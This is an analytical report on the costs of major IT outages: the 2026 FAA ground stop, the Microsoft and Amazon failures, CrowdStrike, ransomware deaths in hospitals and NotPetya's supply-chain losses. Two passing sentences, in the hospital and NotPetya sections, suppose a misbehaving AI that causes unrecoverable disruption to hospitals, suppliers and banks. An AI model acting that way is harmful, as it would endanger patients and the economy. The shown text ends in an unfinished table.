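Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights on 13 November, 9,082 of them at major airlines. The FAA says the stop did not directly cause all of these cancellations. The previous nationwide stop was in January 2023, when contract workers deleted critical files and disabled a system that sends safety notices to pilots. PBS News' *Few airline delays or cancellations a day after FAA outage grounds planes* reports more than 1,300 cancellations by that evening, so the 2026 figure is over nine times as high. The 2026 stop was longer and probably came at a worse time, because an airline can often run a morning flight in the afternoon, but at 8:15 on a Friday evening there was little time left to run delayed flights that day.

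The totals for disrupted flights are hard to reconcile. The Straits Times reports more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days. Konkel (2026), in *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop*, reports more than 10,000 delayed flights on the Friday alone, and adding those to the FAA's figure for cancellations gives over 22,000 for one day. Some flights may be counted twice because airlines delayed them and later cancelled them. The FAA's figure also covers operators other than the major airlines, and other tallies may leave those operators out.

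The investment firm Bernstein estimated that the ground stop would cost the four largest US airlines $345 million or more (Vasile, 2026, *Ground Stop Could Cost U.S. Airlines Hundreds of Millions of Dollars*). This early figure dates from the Monday after the stop, when schedules were just returning to normal. It is less than the $500 million that Delta alone says it lost in the CrowdStrike outage. One plausible reason is that the airlines' own computers kept working in November 2026, so staff could start rebuilding schedules as soon as the FAA let flights resume.

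WHMI's *Nationwide Ground Stop Cost Travelers Nearly $2 Billion* gives a much larger estimate for passengers, covering delays and cancellations from 13 to 16 November. For 1.5 million people, $2 billion is about $1,300 each. If an hour of a passenger's time is worth $50, that is an average delay of about 26 hours, which seems too long. The estimate may cover more passengers, or include other costs such as hotels and missed events. It is probably best to treat it as a sign that passengers lost more than the airlines did. None of these figures would include physical harm from the delay, for example to someone who missed an operation in another city.

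### How retries can keep a repaired service down

The flood at El Dorado did its damage through the volume of messages. A similar overload can occur in online services without a misconfigured router, because most programs resend a request when they get no answer. When a service is struggling, these retries add to its load and can keep it offline after engineers have fixed the original fault.

Microsoft had a similar outage that week, which interrupted Outlook email, the Teams workplace program and the AI assistant Copilot around the world. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) dates it to Wednesday 11 November, and Konkel, writing that Friday, also placed it earlier in the week. But the Associated Press's live coverage is dated 13 November, so either the disruption continued until then or one of the dates is wrong.

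Microsoft traced the trouble partly to a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had started to deploy over the summer. Such a defect has no effect until certain conditions trigger it, as happened with the mismatched field in CrowdStrike's sensor and the abandoned function at Knight Capital. Releasing the fix gradually over months evidently did not reveal the defect. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports that Microsoft also cited more traffic and less server capacity, and that the combination overwhelmed servers as they were recovering. The extra traffic may have been retries, ordinary weekday demand or both.

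An invented example shows how such a loop works. A service can do 1,200 units of work a second. Answering a request takes one unit, and refusing one takes a tenth of a unit, because the server must still accept the connection and send a refusal. Users send 1,000 new requests a second, so the service normally has capacity to spare. Any program whose request fails tries again a second later.

Now suppose a fault cuts capacity to 800 units. In the first second the service answers about 778 requests and rejects 222. In the next second those 222 are retried along with 1,000 new requests, and the service uses more of its capacity on rejections, so it answers only 753 and rejects 469. The number of requests waiting to be retried grows faster every second.

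| Length of the fault | Requests waiting to retry when engineers restore full capacity | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | About 1,400 | The queue clears in about 12 seconds |
| 10 seconds | About 3,700 | The queue keeps growing, and after another 16 seconds the service answers nobody |

The tipping point is 2,000 waiting requests. At that level, 3,000 requests arrive each second, and answering 1,000 while refusing 2,000 uses exactly 1,200 units, so the queue stays the same size. Above that level, the service gets worse even though capacity is 20% higher than ordinary demand. Engineers have already fixed the fault by this stage, so looking for a broken component would not reveal the problem.

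Real users are less persistent than this because many give up, and good software waits longer between attempts. If the programs behind the 3,700 waiting requests each paused for ten seconds, about 370 would return each second instead of all 3,700, and the restored service would clear the queue in about 20 seconds. Engineers can get the same effect by blocking most of the traffic and letting it back in gradually. This is also a form of safe stopping, because turning some users away for a few minutes may be the quickest way to serve all of them again.

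Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that such failures are like a broken traffic light that causes queues at one junction, then sends drivers into the surrounding streets until the whole area is gridlocked. The comparison illustrates well how load moves from one part of a system to another. Retries might be more like a radio phone-in where everyone who hears the engaged tone immediately redials.

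### Amazon's failure of October 2025

Amazon Web Services rents computers, storage and databases to other organisations, many of which run their websites and apps on it. On the night of 19 October 2025, one of its databases, DynamoDB, became unreachable in Amazon's Northern Virginia data centres. A few days later, Amazon published a summary that explains unusually clearly how a short fault became a long outage.

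Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in a directory, which returns a network address. Amazon used three copies of an automatic program to keep the directory up to date, in case one failed. That night one copy was running very slowly. Before it finished writing an old set of addresses to the directory, another copy installed a newer set and began deleting old ones. The slow copy's old set replaced the newer one, and the second copy then deleted it, which left the directory entry for DynamoDB empty. The software could not repair the entry, so staff had to do it by hand. As with Maersk's directory servers, the copies protected against one kind of failure but contributed to another.

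The database was back in under three hours, by 2:40 a.m. Pacific time. But the whole event lasted about fourteen and a half hours, so roughly 80% of it came after Amazon had repaired the original fault.

Much of the delay came from an overload loop. The system that starts new virtual computers for customers keeps track of Amazon's physical servers by renewing a kind of lease with each one, which requires DynamoDB. Many leases lapsed while DynamoDB was down. When it came back, the system tried to renew so many at once that attempts timed out, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. Amazon called this "congestive collapse" and said it had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 a.m. engineers began limiting incoming work and restarting some of the machines, which emptied the queues. All the leases were in place again by 5:28 a.m.

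Automatic safety checks then caused more trouble. Amazon's load balancers, which share traffic among servers, continually test their equipment and stop using anything that fails. New machines were sound but failed these tests because their network settings had not reached them yet. The checks removed useful capacity when it was needed most, until engineers switched off the automatic removal.

This was a common-mode failure for Amazon's customers, who shared one provider, and a cascade within Amazon. Keeping everything in another region was a reasonable fallback, but it did not always work. Customers of Redshift, Amazon's database for large-scale data analysis, had trouble logging in worldwide for part of the night because a defect made Redshift call a service in Virginia.

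Amazon's summary explains the causes of the outage much better than its reach. It lists which Amazon services failed and when, but not how many organisations depended on them or what their users were trying to do. A company that rents out computers may not know whether a particular machine is running a game or a pharmacy's software, so Amazon could not easily have supplied the other terms in the formula.

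### What counts of outages can show

Problem reports from the public are one way to compare such events. Downdetector, the best-known site that collects them, received nearly 6 million from the US in the seven days to 16 November 2026, its highest weekly total in a year, according to Walker. But it recorded only three major outages in the previous 30 days, when five is typical. Nield (2026), in *'Plan for more disruption, not less'*, calls that week the worst for tech outages in 13 years, a claim that must be based on some other measure.

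The two Downdetector figures are compatible. A month can have only a few major outages that are unusually large, or its outages can fall close together, so that one week gets most of the reports. People may also be more likely to report problems when outages are in the news.

Neither figure is good evidence of a trend. If major outages occurred at random at an average of five every 30 days, about a quarter of 30-day periods would have three or fewer, and three or more would fall in the same week about six times a year. Some clustering is therefore normal, which supports the security technologist Bruce Schneier's remark to Walker that people tend to see coincidences as conspiracies. The calculation assumes that outages are independent, which they might not be if many organisations were rushing to install the same security fixes. The government and the companies said they had found no sign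 of a link between the November failures. A count of reports cannot show whether AI contributed to any of them.

User reports are useful for spotting problems quickly and for comparing one week with another on the same site. They are much less reliable for measuring how many people an outage affects. One person can report several times, most people never report anything, and some may name the wrong company, as customers of other banks seem to have done when JPMorgan Chase had its fault. Some failures hardly appear in the reports at all. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that on 17 November the National Security Agency lost an internal network that it uses for classified messages, and its staff presumably did not report the outage on a public website.

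A count of reports also gives every problem equal weight, whether someone cannot open an email or cannot call an ambulance. By that measure, Microsoft's outage would almost certainly rank far above the Optus fault of September 2025, which police have linked to two deaths.

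## Studies of harm to patients

Medical researchers have looked for harm to patients in more direct ways than counting outage reports. One group scanned US hospitals over the Internet during the CrowdStrike outage to see which services had stopped responding. Others studied *ransomware*, malware that locks an organisation's computers until the organisation pays, and compared deaths at the hospitals it hit with deaths elsewhere. The scans covered far more hospitals than the ransomware studies did, but they did not track what happened to patients.

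### Scanning hospitals from outside

Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, used a system they were already building to detect ransomware attacks. It sends messages to a hospital's public-facing computers and records which ones respond. If many stop responding at once, something has probably gone wrong inside the hospital. Because the project had started before the outage on 19 July 2024, the researchers had measurements from the two weeks before it and the two weeks after.

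They studied hospitals that use records software from Epic, a large US supplier, and ran two kinds of scan:

- *Address scans.* Every three hours, a program tried each hospital's Internet addresses and counted how many answered. The researchers recorded an outage if the count was at least two standard deviations from its usual level over the previous two weeks.
- *Record scans.* Every two and a half hours, another program contacted the connection points through which outside apps fetch patient records. If a connection point did not answer, the researchers recorded an outage.

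Immediately after the faulty update, the scans found disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34.0%. Address scans alone detected 460 of these, record scans alone detected 206, and both detected the other 93.

The threshold for the address scans was fairly loose. If a hospital's count varied at random, about 2% of scans on an ordinary day would fall far enough below average to cross it. With eight scans a day, as many as one hospital in six could cross it by chance, so some of the 759 are probably false alarms. The record scans are better evidence. They detected an average of 6 failures a day before the outage, 128 on the day itself and 10.5 a day afterwards.

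Four of the researchers then tried to work out what 1,098 disrupted services were for by visiting the web addresses, searching for identifying text and reading the code behind login pages.

| Category | Services | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Patient care** | 239 (21.8%) | Systems for viewing scans, fetal monitoring, staff access to patient records |
| **Hospital operations** | 169 (15.4%) | Staff rotas, printers, bill payment |
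| **Research** | 58 (5.3%) | Databases for clinical trials |
| **Not relevant or unknown** | 631 (57.5%) | Donation pages, software still in testing |

The total of 1,098 therefore overstates the clinical disruption, though some of the unidentified services may have been important. The patient care category is also broad, since it includes both failed fetal monitors, which could be an emergency, and patients being unable to log in to see test results, which can usually wait.

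Of the hospitals that the address scans flagged, 321 (58.1%) recovered within six hours, and 43 (7.8%) had outages of more than 48 hours. In the record scans, the median outage lasted 5.1 hours. The study describes the 321 and the 43 as services, and Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* (2025) repeats this for the 43. But the percentages match a total of about 553, the number of hospitals that the address scans flagged, and not 1,098 services.

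### CrowdStrike's objections, and one hospital group's account

CrowdStrike called the study "junk science". It told DHI, a health technology news site, that the researchers had not checked whether the computers ran Windows or CrowdStrike's software, had not confirmed any of the failures with the hospitals, and had ignored an unrelated outage at Microsoft's Azure cloud service around the same time.

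These are fair objections to treating 759 as the number of hospitals that CrowdStrike disrupted, but they don't show that the disruption was small. Tully and colleagues say that an address that stops responding is only an indirect sign of trouble. Still, connections to records failed at about 20 times their usual rate, and some hospitals have described what happened to them. At Mass General Brigham, the largest health system in Massachusetts, 45,000 computers crashed and staff switched to paper, according to Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage* (2026).

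Scans can also miss serious failures. ECU Health, which runs nine hospitals in North Carolina, had 8,647 crashes on a network of about 14,500 devices. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025) reports that its central records system kept working throughout, partly because the update arrived at night, when few of the servers that deliver the system were in use. A scan of that system could have found nothing wrong while nurses were unable to reach it from their crashed computers. ECU was also lucky that most of its machines recovered after a restart once CrowdStrike had corrected the file, and only 729 needed a technician.

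Neither the scans nor ECU's account measures what happened to patients. A hospital that could not open its medical images for five hours may have treated everyone safely, or a patient there may have died because of a delayed diagnosis.

### Deaths among patients already in hospital

*Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) provides the best evidence on deaths. It combines a database of ransomware attacks with claims from Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. An earlier working paper with the same title (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay) counts 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021.

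A hospital hit by a cyberattack treats 17–24% fewer patients in the first week, and the number recovers within three weeks, according to the abstract, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted. The patients who still arrive may be sicker or healthier than usual, so a change in their death rate might have nothing to do with the computers. The researchers therefore focused on patients who were already in hospital when the attack began, because the attack could not have affected which of them were admitted.

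These patients need a careful comparison too, because people who are still in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than people who have already left. The researchers used other hospitals to measure this ordinary gap:

1. At similar hospitals that nobody had attacked, patients who were in hospital on the day of the attack died 2.77 percentage points more often than patients whose stays had ended in the previous five weeks.
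2. At the attacked hospitals, the same gap was 3.95 points.
3. The difference between the two gaps, 1.18 points, is an estimate of the effect of the attack.

After adjusting for age, existing illnesses and the type of admission, Neprash and colleagues estimate that the death rate rose by 1.27 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 0.4 to 2.1). The average death rate was 3.74%, so this is an increase of about 34%, or one extra death for every 79 patients.

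Ransomware gangs may not pick hospitals at random. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* found that attacked hospitals were larger and more likely to provide trauma and emergency care. Neprash and colleagues therefore also compared attacked hospitals with hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks later, and found a similar increase of 1.40 points, or 38%. When they left out the two largest attacks, the first estimate fell to 1.15 points and its confidence interval just included zero. The result does not seem to depend on one or two unusual attacks, but it is less certain than the range "34–38%" suggests.

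The working paper's main estimates were somewhat lower. In the 31 most severe attacks, where news reports mentioned diverted ambulances or delayed care, it found that the death rate in hospital rose by 1.28 to 1.87 percentage points. If losing the computers caused the deaths, worse attacks should have a larger effect, as they did here. However, the paper found no clear increase in deaths within 30 days; the estimate was 0.17 points, with an interval of roughly −0.8 to 1.2.

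If an attack kills people who would otherwise have lived for years, deaths within 30 days should rise as well. The interval is wide enough that they may have risen. Attacks might also have hastened the deaths of people who had only weeks to live. Or they might have delayed the discharge of dying patients to their homes or a hospice, which would change where people died but not how many died.

### How harm reaches hospitals that nobody attacked

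An attacked hospital often asks ambulances to go elsewhere. McGlave and colleagues found that ambulance arrivals at attacked hospitals fell by 26% in the first week, while emergency visits across the surrounding region stayed about the same. Nearby hospitals must therefore have taken nearly all of the displaced patients. About 4% of US hospitals were attacked during the six years studied, but the researchers estimate that the attacks affected a quarter of hospital regions.

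*Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed study of this. In May 2021 ransomware disrupted a group of four hospitals in San Diego County for four weeks. The researchers looked at two emergency departments in a different group, whose computers worked normally.

| | Four weeks before | Four weeks of the attack | Four weeks after |
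|---|---|---|---|
| **Visits per day** | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| **Ambulance arrivals** | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| **Patients who left without seeing a clinician** | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| **Median wait for a treatment area** | 21 minutes | 31 minutes | 23 minutes |
| **Confirmed strokes** | 22 | 47 | 28 |
| **Median time to a stroke patient's brain scan** | 19 minutes | 18 minutes | 20 minutes |

Dameff and colleagues report that visits rose by 15% and ambulance arrivals by 35%. These figures probably overstate the effect of the attack, because the study has no comparison group and both visits and ambulance arrivals stayed above their starting levels after the attack. During the attack, visits were about 10% higher and ambulance arrivals about 29% higher than the average of the periods before and after.

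The two departments had twice as many stroke patients but scanned them just as quickly. Staff seem to have protected the most urgent patients at the expense of others, and the number of people who gave up waiting more than doubled. Most of those people were probably not in danger, but some may have had serious conditions that nobody diagnosed.

Patients in cardiac arrest may have fared much worse during one ransomware attack. *Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes* (Pham, Loo and colleagues, 2024) studied two untargeted hospitals next to an attacked group over the same weeks. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 59 studies, reports as its main result that the share of people who survived with good brain function after their hearts stopped outside hospital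 fell from 40% to 4.5%. The fall is alarming, but two hospitals see few of these patients in four weeks, and one such survivor among 22 patients would give 4.5%. A few unusually severe cases could account for much of the change.

Neprash and colleagues found no clear rise in deaths among patients who were already in neighbouring hospitals. For hospitals in the same region, they estimated an increase of 0.13 percentage points on a death rate of 4.0%, and the confidence interval rules out an increase of more than about 11%. This is compatible with the cardiac arrest result, because inpatients already have a bed and a doctor, while someone who collapses at home may face a longer ambulance journey to a crowded emergency department and may die there without being admitted.

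Sending patients elsewhere also requires another hospital within reach. Straw and colleagues quote a finding from *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?* that attacked rural hospitals were four to seven times further from the nearest unaffected hospital than urban ones were.

Even in cities, the extra demand can last for weeks. *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (Abouk and Powell, 2024) covers eight attacks that disrupted 15 Californian hospitals. Chief Healthcare Executive (2024) reports that emergency visits at nearby hospitals stayed higher for up to four weeks, though inpatient admissions there did not change significantly. An attack's effects can also worsen after the first days. At the attacked hospitals, the number of patients fell by more than 8% in the first week and more than 16% in the second, according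 to Healthcare Dive.

### Why a study of WannaCry found no rise in deaths

On Friday 12 May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected 34 trusts (organisations that run hospitals and other services) in the English National Health Service. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) compared them with trusts that escaped infection. Over the following week, the infected trusts had about 6% fewer admissions and 6% fewer emergency visits, and cancelled about 13,500 outpatient appointments. The study found no difference in deaths in emergency departments.

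This result is compatible with the increase that Neprash and colleagues found. A typical trust had 0.3 emergency department deaths a day. The estimated change was zero, with a confidence interval from −0.1 to 0.1, so the study could not rule out an increase of about a third, which is roughly what Neprash and colleagues found.

| Study and patients | Estimated change in deaths | 95% confidence interval |
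|---|---|---|
| Neprash and colleagues: patients already in attacked hospitals | +34% | +11% to +57% |
| McGlave and colleagues: the same kind of patients, deaths within 30 days | +3% | −13% to +19% |
| Neprash and colleagues: patients already in other hospitals in the region | +3% | −4% to +11% |
| Ghafur and colleagues: emergency departments at infected trusts | 0% | About −33% to +33% |

The upper limit for WannaCry would mean about 19 extra deaths across the infected emergency departments in that week. Nationally, deaths in emergency departments fell from 360 in the week before the attack to 310 in the week of the attack, with no sign that the attack contributed to the fall. An extra 19 deaths would be hard to detect against variation of that size.

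The WannaCry study also counted only deaths in emergency departments, so it would have missed a patient who died on a ward because a blood result came late. The American study was designed to find such deaths. Infected trusts also saw 6% fewer emergency patients, so an unchanged number of deaths means a slightly higher death rate per patient. The higher rate does not necessarily mean that the attack harmed patients, since people with minor injuries may have been the most likely to stay away.

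The length of the disruption probably mattered too. A researcher stopped WannaCry from spreading on its first evening by activating a "kill switch", although the disruption lasted about a week. The San Diego attack disrupted care for four weeks, and Dennis and colleagues cite an average of more than 24 days on backup procedures for hospitals that have to use them after a cyberattack. English hospitals also had good fallbacks. Only five infected trusts diverted ambulances, and most other hospitals still had their computers. Ghafur and colleagues warn that nobody knows what would have happened if many more hospitals had lost theirs.

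### What paper can and cannot replace

When a hospital's computers fail, staff usually switch to paper, which works well for information they are creating at that moment, such as notes, drug orders and temperature readings. *When all computers shut down* describes a general hospital that lost all its computers, where staff recorded data by hand and later entered all of it into the restored systems.

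Paper records are a much worse substitute for information that exists only on the computer. After a 2020 attack on Universal Health Services, a large US hospital chain, an employee said that staff had no access to patients' files or histories and that doctors could not see X-rays or CT scans. McGlave and colleagues found that outpatient imaging revenue at attacked hospitals fell by 44% in the first week, although the number of clinicians providing services did not measurably change. The hospitals apparently had enough staff who were unable to do some of their work.

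Straw and colleagues list many ways this can hurt patients. If nobody asked about a patient's allergies at admission, ward staff were unlikely to discover them later. Cancer specialists had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory. Laboratory staff reported more specimens with the wrong name or case number. In one study of patients with broken hips, the share who developed pressure ulcers in hospital rose from 2.1% before a cyberattack to 3.1% afterwards.

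The review is more useful for showing what can go wrong than how often it does. Of its 316 reported harms, 184 come from Reddit posts, which the researchers could not check against medical records. People with bad experiences are also more likely to post than, for example, a nurse whose paper charts worked well. But some staff said their employers had discouraged them from reporting problems, so official records may be incomplete.

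A second set of digital devices can do things that paper cannot. ECU Health had given its clinical staff mobile phones a few months before the CrowdStrike outage. Many of the phones kept working because they did not share the fault, so nurses could use them to give medication safely when the nearest computer had crashed. The phones might have been useless in an attack that took down the records system itself.

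Working on paper also slows staff down, which matters more as patients accumulate. During a 2022 attack on the hospital chain CommonSpirit Health, emergency nurses in Silverdale, Washington, reportedly called 911 for help because they had more patients than they could care for. In the formula for reach, a hospital may therefore have a working fallback for its first 20 patients and none for the next 20.

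### Deaths that nobody could identify one by one

At the rates in the American study, if ransomware struck a hospital with 100 patients, about four would have died anyway, and the attack would add slightly more than one death. Their doctors probably could not tell which death the attack caused, because all the patients who died were seriously ill. The slightly higher death rate would show up only in statistics, whereas a coroner can investigate how a failed emergency call affected a particular person.

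Investigators can sometimes confirm that an attack on computers contributed to a patient's death. Straw and colleagues mention one confirmed death and 170 incidents of patient harm from the 2024 attack on Synnovis, a British laboratory company. Counting only confirmed cases would almost certainly miss most such deaths.

Straw and colleagues also report that Neprash and colleagues attribute 69–76 deaths of Medicare patients to the attacks between 2016 and 2021, or about one a month. Dividing these totals by the increases in the death rate implies that about 5,400 Medicare patients were in hospital when the attacks began. Applying the confidence intervals to that number gives a much wider range of roughly 20 to 120 deaths.

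The true total could lie outside even this range, which leaves out younger patients, people who went to a more distant hospital and most people who arrived after the attack had started. For patients admitted in the first week, McGlave and colleagues found an increase of about 0.5 points, though this is harder to interpret because attacked hospitals changed whom they admitted. If attacks mainly hastened deaths by a few days, or changed where people died, the total would overstate the number of lives cut substantially short. Longer-term harm is largely unmeasured. *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks* (McDill, 2026) describes a $2.4 million project that will look for it at rural hospitals and those serving poorer patients.

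Together, the studies indicate that losing a hospital's computers for days or weeks probably kills some patients. They provide much less evidence about outages lasting a few hours, so it would be a mistake to apply the 34% increase to all 759 hospitals in the CrowdStrike scans. Most of those hospitals recovered the same day, and some never lost their records.

An outage that hit every hospital in a region for several weeks could be considerably worse than the attacks in these studies, because ambulances would have no unaffected hospital nearby. Ransomware gangs also have a reason to make recovery possible, since few hospitals would pay otherwise. NotPetya's creators had no such reason, and a misbehaving AI might not either.

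## Economic losses: statistical studies and models

A company can lose money in an outage even if its own computers keep working, because a supplier can no longer deliver. San Diego hospitals were affected in a similar way when they took in patients from neighbouring hospitals whose computers had been attacked. Correct estimates of an outage's cost can therefore differ several times over, depending on whose losses they count. *Direct loss* falls on the organisations whose computers failed, and *passed-on loss* falls on their customers and suppliers. *Insured loss* is the part of both that insurers pay for.

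### How researchers traced NotPetya through supply chains

The best evidence on passed-on loss comes from Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, a study by economists at the US Federal Reserve. NotPetya suited their purpose because companies mostly caught it through an office in Ukraine, which had little to do with how well their customers in other countries were doing. They worked in three steps:

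1. *Finding the victims.* They searched companies' filings with the US stock market regulator, went through more than 4,500 newspaper articles by hand, and checked the results against a book about the attack. They left out firms in Ukraine and Russia and organisations without public accounts, such as government agencies. Eight listed companies remained, including Maersk, the drug maker Merck and the delivery company FedEx.
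2. *Finding the customers and suppliers.* A commercial database of almost a million business relationships linked the eight to 233 customers and 320 suppliers.
3. *Choosing a comparison group.* They compared each customer with firms of similar size in the same industry and country that did not buy from any of the eight. The data covered 15,781 firms from 2014 to 2018.

They then subtracted the change in profitability at the comparison firms from the change at the victims' customers, much as the ransomware study did with death rates at attacked and unattacked hospitals.

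The paper's example is two American makers of medical equipment. One ships its goods with Maersk, and the other uses Evergreen Marine, which NotPetya did not hit. If both firms' profits fall because hospitals are buying less equipment, the subtraction removes that fall. If profits fall further at the firm that uses Maersk, the extra fall is the estimated effect of NotPetya.

### Customers lost more than the victims did

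The eight victims reported losses of $1.8 billion. Merck lost $670 million, FedEx $400 million, Maersk $300 million and the other five about $450 million between them.

After the attack, the yearly operating profit of the victims' customers, as a share of their assets, fell by 1.3 percentage points relative to the comparison firms. A typical firm in the data earned about 5% of its assets in a year, so the drop was about a quarter of a typical firm's profit. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 2.5 points. Other ways of choosing the comparison firms gave estimates between 1.0 and 1.5 points. Crosignani and colleagues found no clear effect on the victims' suppliers, or on firms that bought from the affected customers.

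The study puts the customers' total loss at $7.3 billion, four times the victims' own. This "four-fold amplification" is its best-known result, but it is much less certain than the finding that customers lost money. According to the paper, the figure combines the 1.3 estimate with the number, profitability and average assets of the customers. The published averages imply that the customers together earned about $560 billion a year, and 1.3% of that is $7.3 billion. But the statistical estimate was a fall in profits equal to 1.3% of assets, not 1.3% of profits. The customers had assets of about $9 trillion, so if all of them had suffered the estimated fall, they would have lost nearly $120 billion a year.

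That is hard to believe for a few weeks of trouble at one supplier. A likely explanation is that the estimate gives every firm equal weight, although the largest quarter of the customers held about 80% of the assets. A small manufacturer that cannot ship its goods may lose much of a year's profit, while the same problem may have little effect on a giant retailer's profit. The $7.3 billion figure is therefore cautious, as the researchers say, but it does not really follow from their main result. The true ratio of passed-on to direct loss could be well above or below four.

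### Spare suppliers, cash and bank credit

Customers that could buy elsewhere did much better. The researchers counted how many suppliers each customer had in the victim's industry:

| Customers | Estimated change in yearly profit, as a share of assets |
|---|---|
| One to four suppliers in that industry | −2.9 points |
| Five or more | +0.2 points (indistinguishable from zero) |

The difference makes sense because a firm that already uses five shipping companies can easily move its containers to the other four, whereas a firm that uses only Maersk has to find a new company at the same time as Maersk's other customers. The study also found larger losses (1.7 points, against 0.4) among customers of research-intensive suppliers, whose products are harder to replace, than among customers of other suppliers. This evidence is weaker because the gap between the two figures is small compared with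 their uncertainty.

Customers covered the shortfall with their own cash and with borrowing. Their long-term debt rose by about one percentage point of assets. The 85 customers covered by confidential data on American bank loans used more of their *credit lines*, which are loans a bank agrees to in advance and a firm can draw on when it needs money. The share they had drawn rose by 4.5 to 8.4 percentage points. Banks judged these firms riskier and charged them higher interest, but the firms were no more likely than others to miss payments, and they did not measurably cut jobs or investment. The attack therefore cost the customers' owners money, but as far as the data can show, their workers did not lose much.

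Within six months, customers had also started 13–15% more relationships with other suppliers in the victim's industry than the comparison firms had. In 2018 they became more likely to drop the victim. They seem to have lined up a replacement before leaving, which suggests that many could not switch quickly during the attack.

Credit worked as a buffer because the banks could still lend. Each of the other buffers in the study also depended on some other part of the economy still working. Liberty Street Economics' *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), a summary by the same researchers, warns that the outcome could have been much worse if NotPetya had hit the banks as well. The outcome could likewise be much worse if a misbehaving AI disrupted suppliers and banks together.

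### A discussant's questions

At a conference in November 2020, the finance scholar Gofman (2020) commented on an earlier draft of *Pirates without Borders*. That draft had ten victims, 209 customers and a $10 billion fall in customers' profits, so the revision lowered the headline loss by more than a quarter. Gofman gave several reasons why the effect might be too large:

- *Matching.* The customers differed from the comparison firms in some ways before the attack, and Gofman wanted closer matches. The revised paper adds a comparison with firms that buy from the same industries as the victims' customers do, and the result barely changes. Profits in the two groups had also followed similar paths before 2017.
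- *Time.* The attack disrupted the victims for weeks, but the study measures profits over two years. Anything else that happened to these customers in 2017 or 2018, and not to the comparison firms, would count as an effect of NotPetya.
- *Shared shocks.* Two customers of the same victim may have a bad year for the same reason, so they are not fully independent pieces of evidence. When the revised paper allows for links between the customer's industry and the supplier's, the confidence interval for the main estimate widens enough to include zero.

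The two-year window seems the most serious of these problems. Annual company accounts do not show whether a company did badly in July or in the autumn. More detailed data might show whether profits fell when the deliveries stopped.

Gofman also thought the damage might be larger than the study suggests. Maersk reimbursed some customers for their extra costs, and one said it received a seven-figure cheque. Those payments moved part of the loss from the customers' accounts to Maersk's. The study also omits customers too small to appear in its databases, and these customers may have had fewer suppliers and less credit.

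Comparing firms can also overstate the total loss, because one firm's loss can be another's gain, as it was for the traders who dealt with Knight Capital. If a Maersk customer could not deliver and a rival in the comparison group made the sale instead, the difference in their profits would include both the customer's lost profit and the rival's extra profit. The economy as a whole would have lost much less.

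### Where NotPetya's $10 billion comes from

Most accounts of NotPetya put the total damage at $10 billion. The number comes from a Wired article, quoted by Xanni (2018), which reported that a White House assessment had found more than $10 billion in damage. Tom Bossert, President Trump's most senior cybersecurity official at the time of the attack, confirmed this to the magazine. Publicly, the White House said only that the attack had caused "billions of dollars in damage" (Insurance Journal, 2018).

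The assessment does not seem to be public, so outsiders can't check which losses it counts. Company reports account for a small part of the total. By late 2017 the security firm Cybereason had counted $1.2 billion in losses that companies had disclosed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, which thought the real costs were probably much higher. The eight firms' later reports came to $1.8 billion.

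It is probably a coincidence that the study's $1.8 billion and $7.3 billion add up to $9.1 billion, close to the White House's $10 billion. The study leaves out Ukrainian firms, and the security company ESET thought 80% of the damage was in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). If that share applied to money, and $1.8 billion were all of the damage elsewhere, Ukraine would have lost about $7 billion, or roughly 6% of its annual output. That seems too high, and ESET may have been counting infected machines rather than money. The $10 billion is best read as an informed official guess that the damage was several times what companies reported.

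### CrowdStrike's $5.4 billion, and who paid it

The usual estimate for the CrowdStrike outage, a direct loss of $5.4 billion, comes from Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024). It covers the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. Parametrix monitors online services and sells insurance against their failure, so it benefits when companies worry about outages. It judged that the outage had disrupted 124 of the 499 companies and applied its own model of what an interruption costs. Its press release, *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), gives an average loss of $44 million per affected company, ranging from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* defines "direct loss" here as lost revenue and extra expenses, and reports that health companies lost the most, at $1.94 billion.

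Parametrix published its estimate five days after the outage, before most companies could have known their own losses. Delta's later claim that it lost $500 million allows a partial check. The model implies losses of about $860 million for six airlines, which would leave about $70 million for each of the other five. That is plausible given how much longer Delta took to recover. However, this check depends on Delta's figure being accurate, and it does not test the much larger estimate for health companies.

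The total omits everyone outside the Fortune 500, including most hospitals and every company abroad. Parametrix also says it did not count the "ripple effect" on firms that rely on the affected companies. NotPetya stopped many of its victims for three or four weeks, long enough for customers to run out of stock, while most companies hit by CrowdStrike's file were working again within days. Multiplying the $5.4 billion by four, as the NotPetya study might suggest, would therefore be a mistake.

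Insurers paid for only a small part of the loss:

| Estimate of insured loss | Range |
|---|---|
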